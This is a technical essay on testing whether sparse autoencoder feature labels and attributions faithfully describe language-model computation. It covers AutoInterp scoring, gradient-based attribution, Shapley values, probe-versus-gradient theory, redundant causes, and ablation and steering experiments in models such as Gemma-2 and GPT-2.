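# Testing whether sparse autoencoder feature attributions are faithful when the true mechanism is unknown

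## What a feature explanation claims, and why it is hard to check

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its developers design the training procedure, but they don't write the rules that the trained network follows. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover those rules from the network's internal numbers. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that splits the model's internal state into thousands of units called features. Each feature gets a verbal label, such as "words about returning", and attribution methods estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Together, the label and the estimate appear to explain why the model produced that output. The explanation is faithful if the model actually computed the output that way. This is hard to check for an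 ordinary language model because there is no record of the true computation to compare the explanation with.

### From activations to features

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds a list of numbers for that token, called the activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that much of this research relies on, the list has 2,304 entries. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), expresses the residual stream at any layer as the initial encoding of the tokens plus everything the layers have added up to that point. The additions come from attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and MLP layers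 (multi-layer perceptrons), which apply a nonlinear function to each position separately.

Single neurons, the individual entries of an activation vector, often respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting the vector one neuron at a time works badly. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature would then correspond to a direction, a pattern across many neurons, and the directions would overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that for large language models this is still a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to several unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and methods like the SAE can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Finding such features is therefore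 weak evidence for superposition.

An SAE rewrites the activation vector $h$ as a sum:

$$h = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ (how strongly it fires), $d_i$ is its decoder direction (the vector it adds), $b$ is a constant bias, and $\varepsilon$ is the SAE error, the part of $h$ that the SAE fails to rebuild. An encoder computes the $z_i$ from $h$ and sets most of them to zero. The dictionary of features is much larger than the vector: common SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have 16,384 or 65,536 features per layer. In the standard version, training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a large body of text:

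$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b$$

The first term penalises the SAE error. The second penalises total feature activation, which pushes most features to zero, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Developers usually fix the length of the decoder directions, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match. Some newer variants drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

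Neither term depends on how the model later uses $h$. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the activations well and still divide them into parts that the model does not use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of two underlying features that always occur together in the data, which training on reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate.

The SAE error is not negligible either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on GPT-4 in which replacing real activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE worsened the model's predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. It also cites evidence that much of the error is predictable from the activation itself, so the error contains structure as well as noise, and an explanation that lists only features omits that structure.

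Sharkey and colleagues also point out that an SAE decomposes the inputs and outputs of the model's mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves. A transcoder partly addresses this limit. It has the same sparse design, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features model what the layer does. It may still compute the right output in a different way from the layer, and the replacement models that researchers build from transcoders have the same problem.

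### From a label to an attribution

A trained SAE produces unlabelled features, too many for people to inspect by hand. Automated interpretability (AutoInterp) uses other language models to label them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of text through the model being studied and recorded where each feature fired. To label a feature, an explainer model received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens emphasised, and wrote a description. One feature fired in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its label was, roughly, prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

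A scorer model then receives the label and a set of other excerpts, and the score measures how well it predicts the feature's behaviour from the label. In detection scoring, the scorer predicts which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it classifies whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, the oldest method, it estimates the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, uses a form of detection with 14 excerpts per feature: ten random ones, two on which the feature activates most strongly, and two sampled with a preference for strong activations.

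The choice of excerpts affects both the label and the score. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer model that sees only the strongest examples tends to write a precise label that misses the feature's weaker activations, while examples from the whole range can produce a label too broad to be useful. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. On three of their four metrics, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Some test sets also reveal the correct answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a rule that ignored the explanation and used only the unlabelled marks on the test excerpts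 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.905, against 0.838 for the language-model scorers. This casts more doubt on how high the scores are than on how they rank features, which the paper does not show to be wrong.

The last step, attribution, concerns a single output. Suppose a model reads "the price will return", the feature above fires on the last word, and the model predicts "to". An attribution method assigns a number to the feature's contribution to that prediction. Combining this number with the feature's label gives the explanation that the model predicted "to" partly because it had recognised a return.

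### Three claims of rising strength

That sentence can mean three different things.

- The feature marks a concept in the data. It fires on words about returning and seldom elsewhere.
- Changing the feature changes the output. If it had been off, the model would have given "to" a lower probability.
- The feature is a step in the model's own computation. The model registers the return as a distinct quantity, and later layers use that quantity to choose "to". This is mechanistic faithfulness.

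AutoInterp, in its usual form, bears only on whether the feature marks a concept. To find out whether it affects the output, researchers have to intervene in the running model, and a handful of interventions recur throughout the literature:

- Zero ablation sets the feature's activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a sample of text.
- Resampling ablation sets it to the value it had on another input, picked at random.
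- Patching sets it to the value from a chosen contrasting prompt, for example running "the capital of France is" with a value from "the capital of Italy is" to see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome.
- Steering adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation vector.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compare the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature. If they had used the model's original activation as the baseline, the measured change would also have included the loss of everything the SAE fails to reconstruct.

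A feature can mark a concept clearly and have little of the effect that its label suggests. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features of two Gemma-2 models in two ways. Both scores use the list of tokens that a feature's decoder direction favours when projected directly onto the vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on that list, and the output score measures how far amplifying the feature makes the model favour tokens on it. One feature that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Another, whose list consists of forms of "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Features rarely scored high on both. A feature with a near-zero output score can still affect the output in a way that its label does not suggest. When Arad and colleagues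 steered strongly with the "primary" feature, the model repeated the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

A low AutoInterp score is also poor evidence that a feature does nothing. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) adds that a feature can help determine where attention goes without corresponding to any recognisable token on either side.

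Before SAEs became common, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) made the same distinction between information that a model encodes and information that it uses. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL whose labels, written by GPT-4, had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Only 64% of the test strings that fitted a label activated its neuron, and the labels covered only half of the strings that activated the neurons. They also explain how a label that is half wrong can get a perfect score. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label says "2000 and 2001", the error can lower the score only if "2001" appears in the excerpts used for scoring. There were ten of these, five with top activations and five random, and "2001" would hardly ever appear among the random five. When Huang and colleagues swapped neuron values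 between inputs, they found no evidence that the neurons carried the labelled concepts to the output. Neurons are a harder case than SAE features because so many of them have several meanings, so the result counts more against trusting the score than against SAEs.

Inferring a mechanism from an effect is harder still. Later layers respond to many directions in the activation vector, so removing any one of them can change the output, whether or not the model treats that direction as a unit. If the SAE merges the two underlying features described earlier, which always occur together, ablating the merged feature may change the output a great deal, yet the explanation shows one step where the model has two. Barez and colleagues recommend checking a feature for necessity (the behaviour disappears without it), sufficiency (the feature alone produces the behaviour) and specificity (the effect matches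 the concept). These tests are demanding, but the merged feature could pass all three.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found a version of this problem with the simplest features available, those that respond to a single word. Zero ablation lowered the model's raw score for that word (its logit) in 178 of 208 layer conditions, which is good evidence of an effect. But the effect differed between SAE families, even on the same base model. The damage lasted with some families, while with LlamaScope the word returned to within a factor of two of its old rank 96–98% of the time. The model's computation cannot depend on which SAE is later trained on it, so at least part of what these ablations measured is a property of the SAE.

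A feature can have inconsistent effects and still be part of a real mechanism. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and found that few of them consistently pushed the output in one direction. The effects were most scattered for features associated with tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. A real copying step would also have scattered effects, since the word to be copied changes each time. But because effects can vary this much, an attribution from one prompt is weak evidence of what the feature will do in the next.

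### Why there is no answer key

Anyone who holds a model's weights can inspect all of its weights and activations, but they don't have a list of the features the model itself uses or how those features combine. Training selects weights that predict text well and doesn't produce such a list. Barez and colleagues state the difficulty formally. Suppose the activations $h$ come from some dictionary $D^*$ with sparse coefficients $z^*$, so that $h = D^* z^* + \text{noise}$. An SAE would be trustworthy if training were sure to recover $D^*$ and $z^*$, apart from the order and scale of the features. The classical guarantees of recovery require feature directions that barely overlap, a condition that language models probably don't meet. It is also uncertain whether a unique $D^*$ exists.

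When the true mechanism is unknown, human judgment cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. People can judge only plausibility. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition. They note that a person might do such sums with simple carries, whereas the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. An explanation based on carries would have been plausible and predicted the right answers, but it would have been false.

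Feature labels are especially prone to this because people usually write them by looking for a pattern in the examples that activate a feature most strongly. According to Sharkey and colleagues, this method often yields plausible explanations even for arbitrary directions in activation space, which is why random baselines matter so much for SAEs.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies, so a search for inputs on which it fails will always succeed. They still consider faithfulness a useful standard, but propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. That degree of faithfulness is itself hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different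 results from one task or model to the next. Researchers have ground truth only when someone has built in a known mechanism, for instance by compiling a simple program into a network's weights, and a method that recovers such a program may still fail on a model that learned from ordinary text.

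## How attributions are computed, and what theory says they can establish

To measure how much a feature affects an output, researchers use the indirect effect, which is the change in a chosen output measure when one internal component takes another value and the rest of the model runs on. For an SAE feature with activation $z_i$, a prompt $x$ and an output measure $m$, such as the log-probability of a word, it is

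$$\text{IE}_i = m(x \mid z_i \leftarrow z_i') - m(x)$$

where $z_i'$ is the replacement value. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the example of the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", with $m$ as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They patch a component from the plural prompt into the singular one and measure how far $m$ moves towards "are". When there is no natural second prompt, they use zero ablation.

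Two people studying the same feature can get different attributions if they choose different output measures or replacement values. They must also decide how to handle the SAE error. Marks and colleagues hold it at its original value while they change the feature. Recomputing the error after each change, as the original activation minus the new reconstruction, would cancel the change exactly, so every feature would have zero effect.

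### Gradients in place of interventions

An exact indirect effect takes a separate run of the model for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by using gradients. The gradient gives the rate at which $m$ changes as each activation changes, and one backward pass through the model computes it for all activations at once. Taylor's theorem then relates this rate to the effect of a larger change:

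$$m(z_i') = m(z_i) + (z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}(z_i' - z_i)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial z_i^2} + \dots$$

Attribution patching keeps the first-order term and drops the rest:

$$\text{IE}_i \approx (z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i} = d_i \cdot \nabla_h m$$

The second equation follows from the chain rule, because the feature enters the activation vector $h$ as $z_i d_i$. Suppose a feature for words about returning has an activation of 4, and moving $h$ by one unit along its decoder direction would raise the logit of "to" by 0.1. Attribution patching then predicts that ablating the feature to zero will lower the logit by 0.4. Two forward passes (one per prompt) and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature.

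The gradient is the slope at the feature's current value, and an ablation can move the feature a long way from there. Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, average the slope over the whole route from the old value to the new one:

$$\text{IE}_i = (z_i' - z_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{z_i + t(z_i' - z_i)} dt$$

When one feature moves alone, this is an equality, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, an average over a few points replaces the integral, and Marks and colleagues use ten. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate that running the method separately for each attention head takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more. Moving many components along the route together takes less compute, but it changes what the method measures.

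### Where the gradient estimate fails

Marks and colleagues checked attribution patching and integrated gradients against the true indirect effects of SAE features and SAE errors in Pythia-70M, using 30 inputs in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. Attribution patching was accurate for most of the model, but it underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did much better. They therefore used integrated gradients to select the features in their sparse feature circuits.

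Kramár and colleagues traced such underestimates in attention heads and neurons to two causes. The first is saturation. An attention head distributes its attention with a softmax, which becomes flat when nearly all the weight falls on one token. The gradient there is close to zero, even if a different input would move the attention elsewhere. To correct for this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after. The second cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total falls to 0.025, a twentieth of the true value. To reduce such cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the results.

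Zhang and Wang studied the size of the error more generally. It comes mainly from the second-order term in the expansion above, which depends on how the rest of the network responds to the change. The curvature of the component's own activation function is a poor guide to this term. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% of the range of true effects (Gemma-2-2B on comparing numbers) to 69% (Pythia-410M on recalling facts). In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.765 but an estimated effect of 0.174, so its rank fell from 7th to 27th.

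They propose a reliability score that flags doubtful estimates, followed by a second-order correction. The correction takes two backward passes per component, whereas a real patch takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer, so there seems to be little reason to use the correction on a short list of flagged components. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all components by the gradient estimate, then running real patches on those at the top. This removes false positives, but a component whose effect is badly underestimated may rank too low to be patched.

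SAE features seem to be an easier case than attention heads. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 (5 and 9) on 50 prompts, and the gradient estimates correlated with the true single-feature effects at 0.9996 or better. The estimates are probably this accurate because one feature is usually a small part of the activation vector, and the second-order error shrinks with the square of the change. A correlation wouldn't reveal estimates that were all too small by the same factor, but the average absolute errors were also small. So attribution patching is a good substitute for ablating SAE features one at a time in the middle and later layers of a small model.

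The result does not hold when several features change at once. Changing two features together adds a term proportional to $\partial^2 m / \partial z_i \partial z_j$ to the expansion, and no single-feature estimate includes this term.

### Sharing credit between features

Shapley values are one way to deal with features that act together. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who had earned it jointly, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine-learning models under the name SHAP. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in a set $S$ keep their activations and all the others sit at a baseline, such as zero. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the difference it makes when it is switched on, averaged over every order in which one could switch on all $n$ features:

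$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The values always add up to the difference between the full output and the baseline output, and interchangeable features get equal shares. An exact calculation runs through $2^n$ sets, so for large numbers of features SHAP relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

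These methods give different attributions even when the output is as simple as $\min(1, a+b)$, with features $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1. Either feature alone would produce the full output of 1.

The sum $a+b$ is 2, which is in the flat part of the function, so the gradient for each feature is 0. Ablating $a$ alone leaves $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, so its ablation effect is also 0, and the same is true of $b$. Ablating both removes the whole output. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Whichever feature comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. Integrated gradients also give 0.5 each if both features move from 0 to 1 together, because the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. If $a$ moves alone while $b$ stays at 1, integrated gradients give $a$ an attribution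 of 0, as single ablation does.

The functions $(a+b)/2$ and $ab$ also produce this output at this point. The first adds the two features' contributions, and the second is zero unless both features are nonzero.

| Contribution of each feature at $a = b = 1$ | $\min(1, a+b)$ | $(a+b)/2$ | $ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ablating that feature alone | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
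| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, both features moving together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ablating both features (total effect) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every number in the table is correct for some question. For $\min(1, a+b)$, 0 is the correct effect of removing one feature, but it is badly wrong as the effect of removing both. Calling an attribution "faithful" is therefore meaningful only if we specify the intervention whose effect it is supposed to give.

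The table also bears on mechanistic faithfulness, because it shows that an attribution can measure the effect of its intervention exactly and still not determine the mechanism. Shapley values are the same for all three functions, although in one the features duplicate each other and in another each has an effect only when the other is present. Single ablations do distinguish the three functions, but they give a redundant feature the same score of 0 as a feature with no role.

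### Taking a named intervention as the target

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, make the intervention part of the definition. Let $H$ be the model's activations on a prompt, at every token position after the first, and let $F(H)$ be the log-probability of the answer. An intervention, such as steering or zero ablation, adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activations. The intervention attribution is the first-order effect of the edit, averaged over prompts:

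$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\bigr]$$

This is attribution patching with the intervention written into the formula. Many researchers instead choose features by how closely their activations track a behaviour across ordinary prompts, for example by correlation, and then steer or ablate those features. Guo and colleagues ask whether observing activations on ordinary prompts, which is easier, can replace attribution patching. They prove that such observations do not in general determine $\alpha$, however one analyses them.

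Their proof works by building a second model that nobody could tell apart from the first by observation. Take two prompts with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, and choose a direction $v$ at right angles to the difference $x_1 - x_2$. For any number $t$, define

$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v \cdot (x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero on $x_1$, and also on $x_2$ because $v$ is perpendicular to $x_2 - x_1$. The two functions therefore agree on all the data, so every correlation, test statistic and probe fitted to that data is the same for both. But their slopes along $v$ differ by $t$, which can be any number, so the data cannot determine the effect of steering along $v$, or even its sign. With more prompts, the same argument applies to any edit whose average has a component outside the span of the observed differences between activations.

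Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups of at most eleven that shared a task, an answer and a length. Eleven prompts span at most ten directions in a space of thousands, so most of a steering edit would be expected to lie outside the span, and in the median case more than 99.9% of it did. A larger and more varied sample would cover more directions. The theorem also assumes that only the observations and some smoothness constrain the model's response. Someone who has the weights can avoid the problem by computing the gradient. The theorem challenges the inference from "this feature tracks the behaviour" to "changing this feature will change the behaviour".

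Even with enough data, that inference can go wrong. A common way to make it is to fit a linear probe, a straight-line prediction of the output from a feature's activity, and multiply its slope by the average size of the edit. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between this prediction $\rho$ and the attribution $\alpha$ is always the sum of three parts:

$$\rho - \alpha = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}$$

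The Stein residual arises when the response is curved, because the probe fits one line across different prompts, while the gradient is the local slope at each prompt. For example, if an activation is always $-1$ or $1$ and the output is its cube, the line through the two points has slope 1, but the gradient at both is 3.

The omitted-variable term arises when the observed activity is accompanied by other changes that the edit does not make. Suppose two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first has a slope of 1, but steering the first does not change the output. The same term covers changes at token positions that the probe leaves out.

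The edit–gradient covariance is zero for steering because the edit is the same on every prompt. Ablation removes more on prompts where the feature fires strongly, and the model may also be more sensitive on those prompts. In that case, the average edit times the average slope misses part of the effect. In the paper's example for this term, the activation is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the output is a quarter of its square. The probe predicts that ablation will lower the average output by 0.5, while the first-order attribution is $-1$, a predicted drop of 1. The actual drop is 0.5, so the probe is right and the attribution is off by a factor of two. A large gap between them therefore does not always mean the probe is wrong.

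### How the predictions fared in real models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer, on eleven tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. They chose features on 7,063 prompts, mainly with a statistical importance score called FDFI, and ran the measurements on another 1,755. For the chosen features, the median attribution was 3–5% of the probe's slope.

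The attribution matched the real effect of very small steering steps almost perfectly, with the right sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task. This is a weak test because a gradient should predict the effect of a tiny step, and these steps changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1% in the median case.

Zero ablation of single features is a more demanding test. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient prediction had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe's disadvantage is real but smaller than these figures suggest, partly because of how predictions were scored. The probe used only the last token position, so it predicted no change for features that were inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. They also tried probes that averaged over positions, which removed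 nearly all of the zero predictions. Those probes still overstated the effects several times over, and on the two Gemma models they had the wrong sign about half the time.

The gradient predictions were less reliable for the size of an effect than for its sign. Within a task, the correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only about 0.6 for the Gemma models.

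For example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first among 39 for this task moved the probability to 0.353. Ablating the feature it ranked 23rd moved the probability to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large, so on this prompt the 23rd feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The gradient closely predicted both changes. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that admitted only tasks where attribution had done better than FDFI. This was the only task that qualified, and the example illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

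The more systematic comparison covers 28 combinations of model and task. When Guo and colleagues steered by one standard deviation, the attribution identified the feature with the strongest response per unit of steering in all 28, while FDFI did so in 4, about as many as expected by chance. They also selected sets of up to ten features and ablated each set on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in every case. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of 28 cases, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include no difference.

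All of this holds near the model's normal operating range. When Guo and colleagues steered a feature by as much as its highest observed activation, the real response differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size in 4–24% of cases. People who want a visible change in the text not unusually steer five times as far. At that distance, the difference was this large for about two thirds to three quarters of the FDFI-selected features, and the attribution found the strongest feature in only 5 of the 28 combinations, close to the 3.3 expected from random choice.

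Adding up single-feature attributions is also risky. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", Guo and colleagues ablated ten features together, first using a set chosen by FDFI and then one chosen by attribution. For both sets, the summed attributions predicted that "Italian" would become more likely, but it became less likely. The two features they also ablated singly on that prompt had effects close to those predicted.

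### Redundant causes and chains that do not connect

Philosophers of causation have long known about the problem with $\min(1, a+b)$. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. A test that removes one throw at a time identifies neither as a cause, because the bottle still breaks. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has the same problem, because nearly all of its causal methods test what happens when one component changes. For example, a feature for geographical terms and a feature for political terms might both promote country names. On a narrow set of questions where both always fire, neither would seem to matter when tested alone.

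A related case is preemption, in which one cause keeps another from acting. Researchers have found backup attention heads in language models that take over when the main head is removed. Mueller writes that ablation will find the main head but miss the backup. But if the backup made up for the loss completely, removing either head alone would not change the output, and ablation would miss both.

Testing every combination of components would solve the problem, but there are far too many combinations. Mueller recommends both ablating a component where it is active and injecting it where it is not. In the $\min(1, a+b)$ example, raising $a$ from 0 to 1 while $b$ is off raises the output from 0 to 1, which shows the effect of $a$ that the ablation missed. This test requires prompts where both features are off, so varied data helps.

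It is unclear how often single ablations miss features for this reason. Mueller notes that when several components in a network promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so ablating any one of them has a measurable effect. Mueller also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated the two-rocks situation in a large language model. Backup heads, however, were already well documented. Single ablations might miss SAE features more often than other components, since a large dictionary can divide one concept among several features that fire together, but this is conjecture.

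Mueller is also concerned that causal dependence does not always pass along a chain. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder. Similarly, feature A in a network may strongly affect feature B, and B may strongly affect the output, while A has almost no overall effect on the output because it also triggers something that counteracts B. Someone who reads a diagram of connected features as a chain of causes may therefore wrongly conclude that the first feature strongly affects the output, even if every link is correct.

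The opposite mistake is to discard features that have little effect on the output but are needed to explain an intermediate step. Marks and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. It contained a layer-3 feature for "the next item in a sequence", with nothing leading into it. Mueller applied their method again with that feature's activation as the output measure. The new circuit had features for particular numbers in the earliest layer, followed by features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. The original analysis had left out most of these features because it kept only those that affected the final prediction.

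The new circuit also contained a feature for citation markers, probably because the sample text contained many citations. Tracing every intermediate step would soon produce a diagram too large to read. Mueller advises keeping some of these local links and treating each one as a claim about the two features it joins. A claim about features further apart needs its own test, unless everything between them passes through a single bottleneck.

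## Ablating and steering single features

A gradient-based attribution predicts the effect of an intervention, so researchers can check it by carrying out the intervention. For single SAE features, they mostly use ablation and steering. Ablation shows whether a feature was necessary on a given prompt, and steering shows whether adding the feature's direction is enough to produce an effect. But ablation tends to miss important features, and strong steering can produce effects that have little to do with the feature's role in ordinary text.

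### Necessity and sufficiency

In the earlier example, a model continues "the price will return" with "to". If zeroing the feature for returning lowers the probability of "to" from 0.5 to 0.2, the feature was necessary for 0.3 of that probability on this prompt. If adding the feature's decoder direction on the prompt "the price will fluctuate" makes "to" more likely, the direction was sufficient for that increase on that prompt.

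Neither result implies the other. If the output is $\min(1, a+b)$ and both features are on, each feature is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the output is $ab$, each is necessary but neither is sufficient alone. Both results also depend on which other features the prompt activates. The feature for returning might be necessary in a short sentence and redundant in a longer one that has already mentioned the price going back down.

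### Why ablation misses features

If ablating a feature has no effect, the feature may do nothing, or something else in the model may have compensated for its loss. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google, represents who is speaking, which could be the default assistant, a persona such as a talking dog, or a character in a story. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it. They attribute this to two kinds of redundancy. An SAE often splits one concept among several features, so removing one leaves the others in place. The model also holds the same information at several tokens, so it can recover the behaviour from another position. They therefore relied on steering, which adds a signal and so doesn't require removing every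 copy.

This explanation is plausible, but the ablations would also have failed if the features accompanied the behaviour without causing it. Switching to a test that more features pass doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Ablating all the suspected carriers together is more informative. Hoang and colleagues did this in Gemma-2-2B for tasks whose answers depend on the prompt. In one task, the prompt pairs sets of trigger words with labels, and the model has to find a set of triggers among distracting words and give its label. They selected the features that were active on nearly all examples of the task and ablated them together at the last token. On examples that the intact model got right, removing nine features from a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead removed each of 20 other sets of nine features that were active about as often and as strongly, accuracy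 averaged 93.6%. The nine selected features were necessary as a group, though this doesn't show that any one of them was. The effect was smaller with a ReLU SAE at the same layer, where removing the 25 features selected in the same way lowered accuracy only to 76.5%.

Feature splitting also seems to matter for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Features with directions close to that of a linear probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, which suggests that a good set should include the split parts of a concept.

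Zero ablation also has no effect on a feature that is already off. This can distort comparisons across many prompts, because a method can appear to predict effects well merely by identifying which features are on.

When Hoang and colleagues compared reconstructions with and without a single feature, the model ran without the SAE's reconstruction error in both cases. For the group ablations, they added the original error back, which leaves the rest of the activation intact. But the error may contain part of the concept that the SAE failed to capture, and that part could act as a backup for the ablated features.

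### Why steering succeeds too easily

Steering requires choosing a strength, and the right one is rarely clear. Danilov and colleagues added or subtracted twice the feature's highest activation in their data, at every token. The model would rarely, if ever, produce such a value. Subtraction is even less natural, because an SAE feature's activation cannot fall below zero. Subtracting the feature's direction where it is already off moves the activation vector somewhere unusual without making the concept any more absent. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that these edits are unnatural. They interpret only the kind of effect and its consistency, not how the effect varies with strength.

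Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that stronger steering made responses less relevant to the user's instruction with every method they tried in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods. In the earlier layers, increasing the strength past a certain point also made the target concept less evident in the text.

Steering at high strength often has a consistent effect even when the direction is random. Danilov and colleagues had a language model compare steered outputs with normal ones and look for a coherent change. A feature passed if the change appeared in at least 10 of 12 outputs in at least two of six groups. They then tested 50 random directions per layer, scaled to match the real features. The pass rates were 72% at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a special role.

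The content of the effects distinguished real features from random directions better. Among the random directions that passed, 69–85% had effects that varied too much between groups to classify, compared with 21–26% of the real features. Fifteen real features made a persona or narrator behave like an AI assistant, and no random direction did. This is only weak evidence of a difference, because the effect was also rare among real features. At layer 9, 8 of the 108 selected features had it, and at that rate only two or three of the 36 random directions that passed would be expected to have it.

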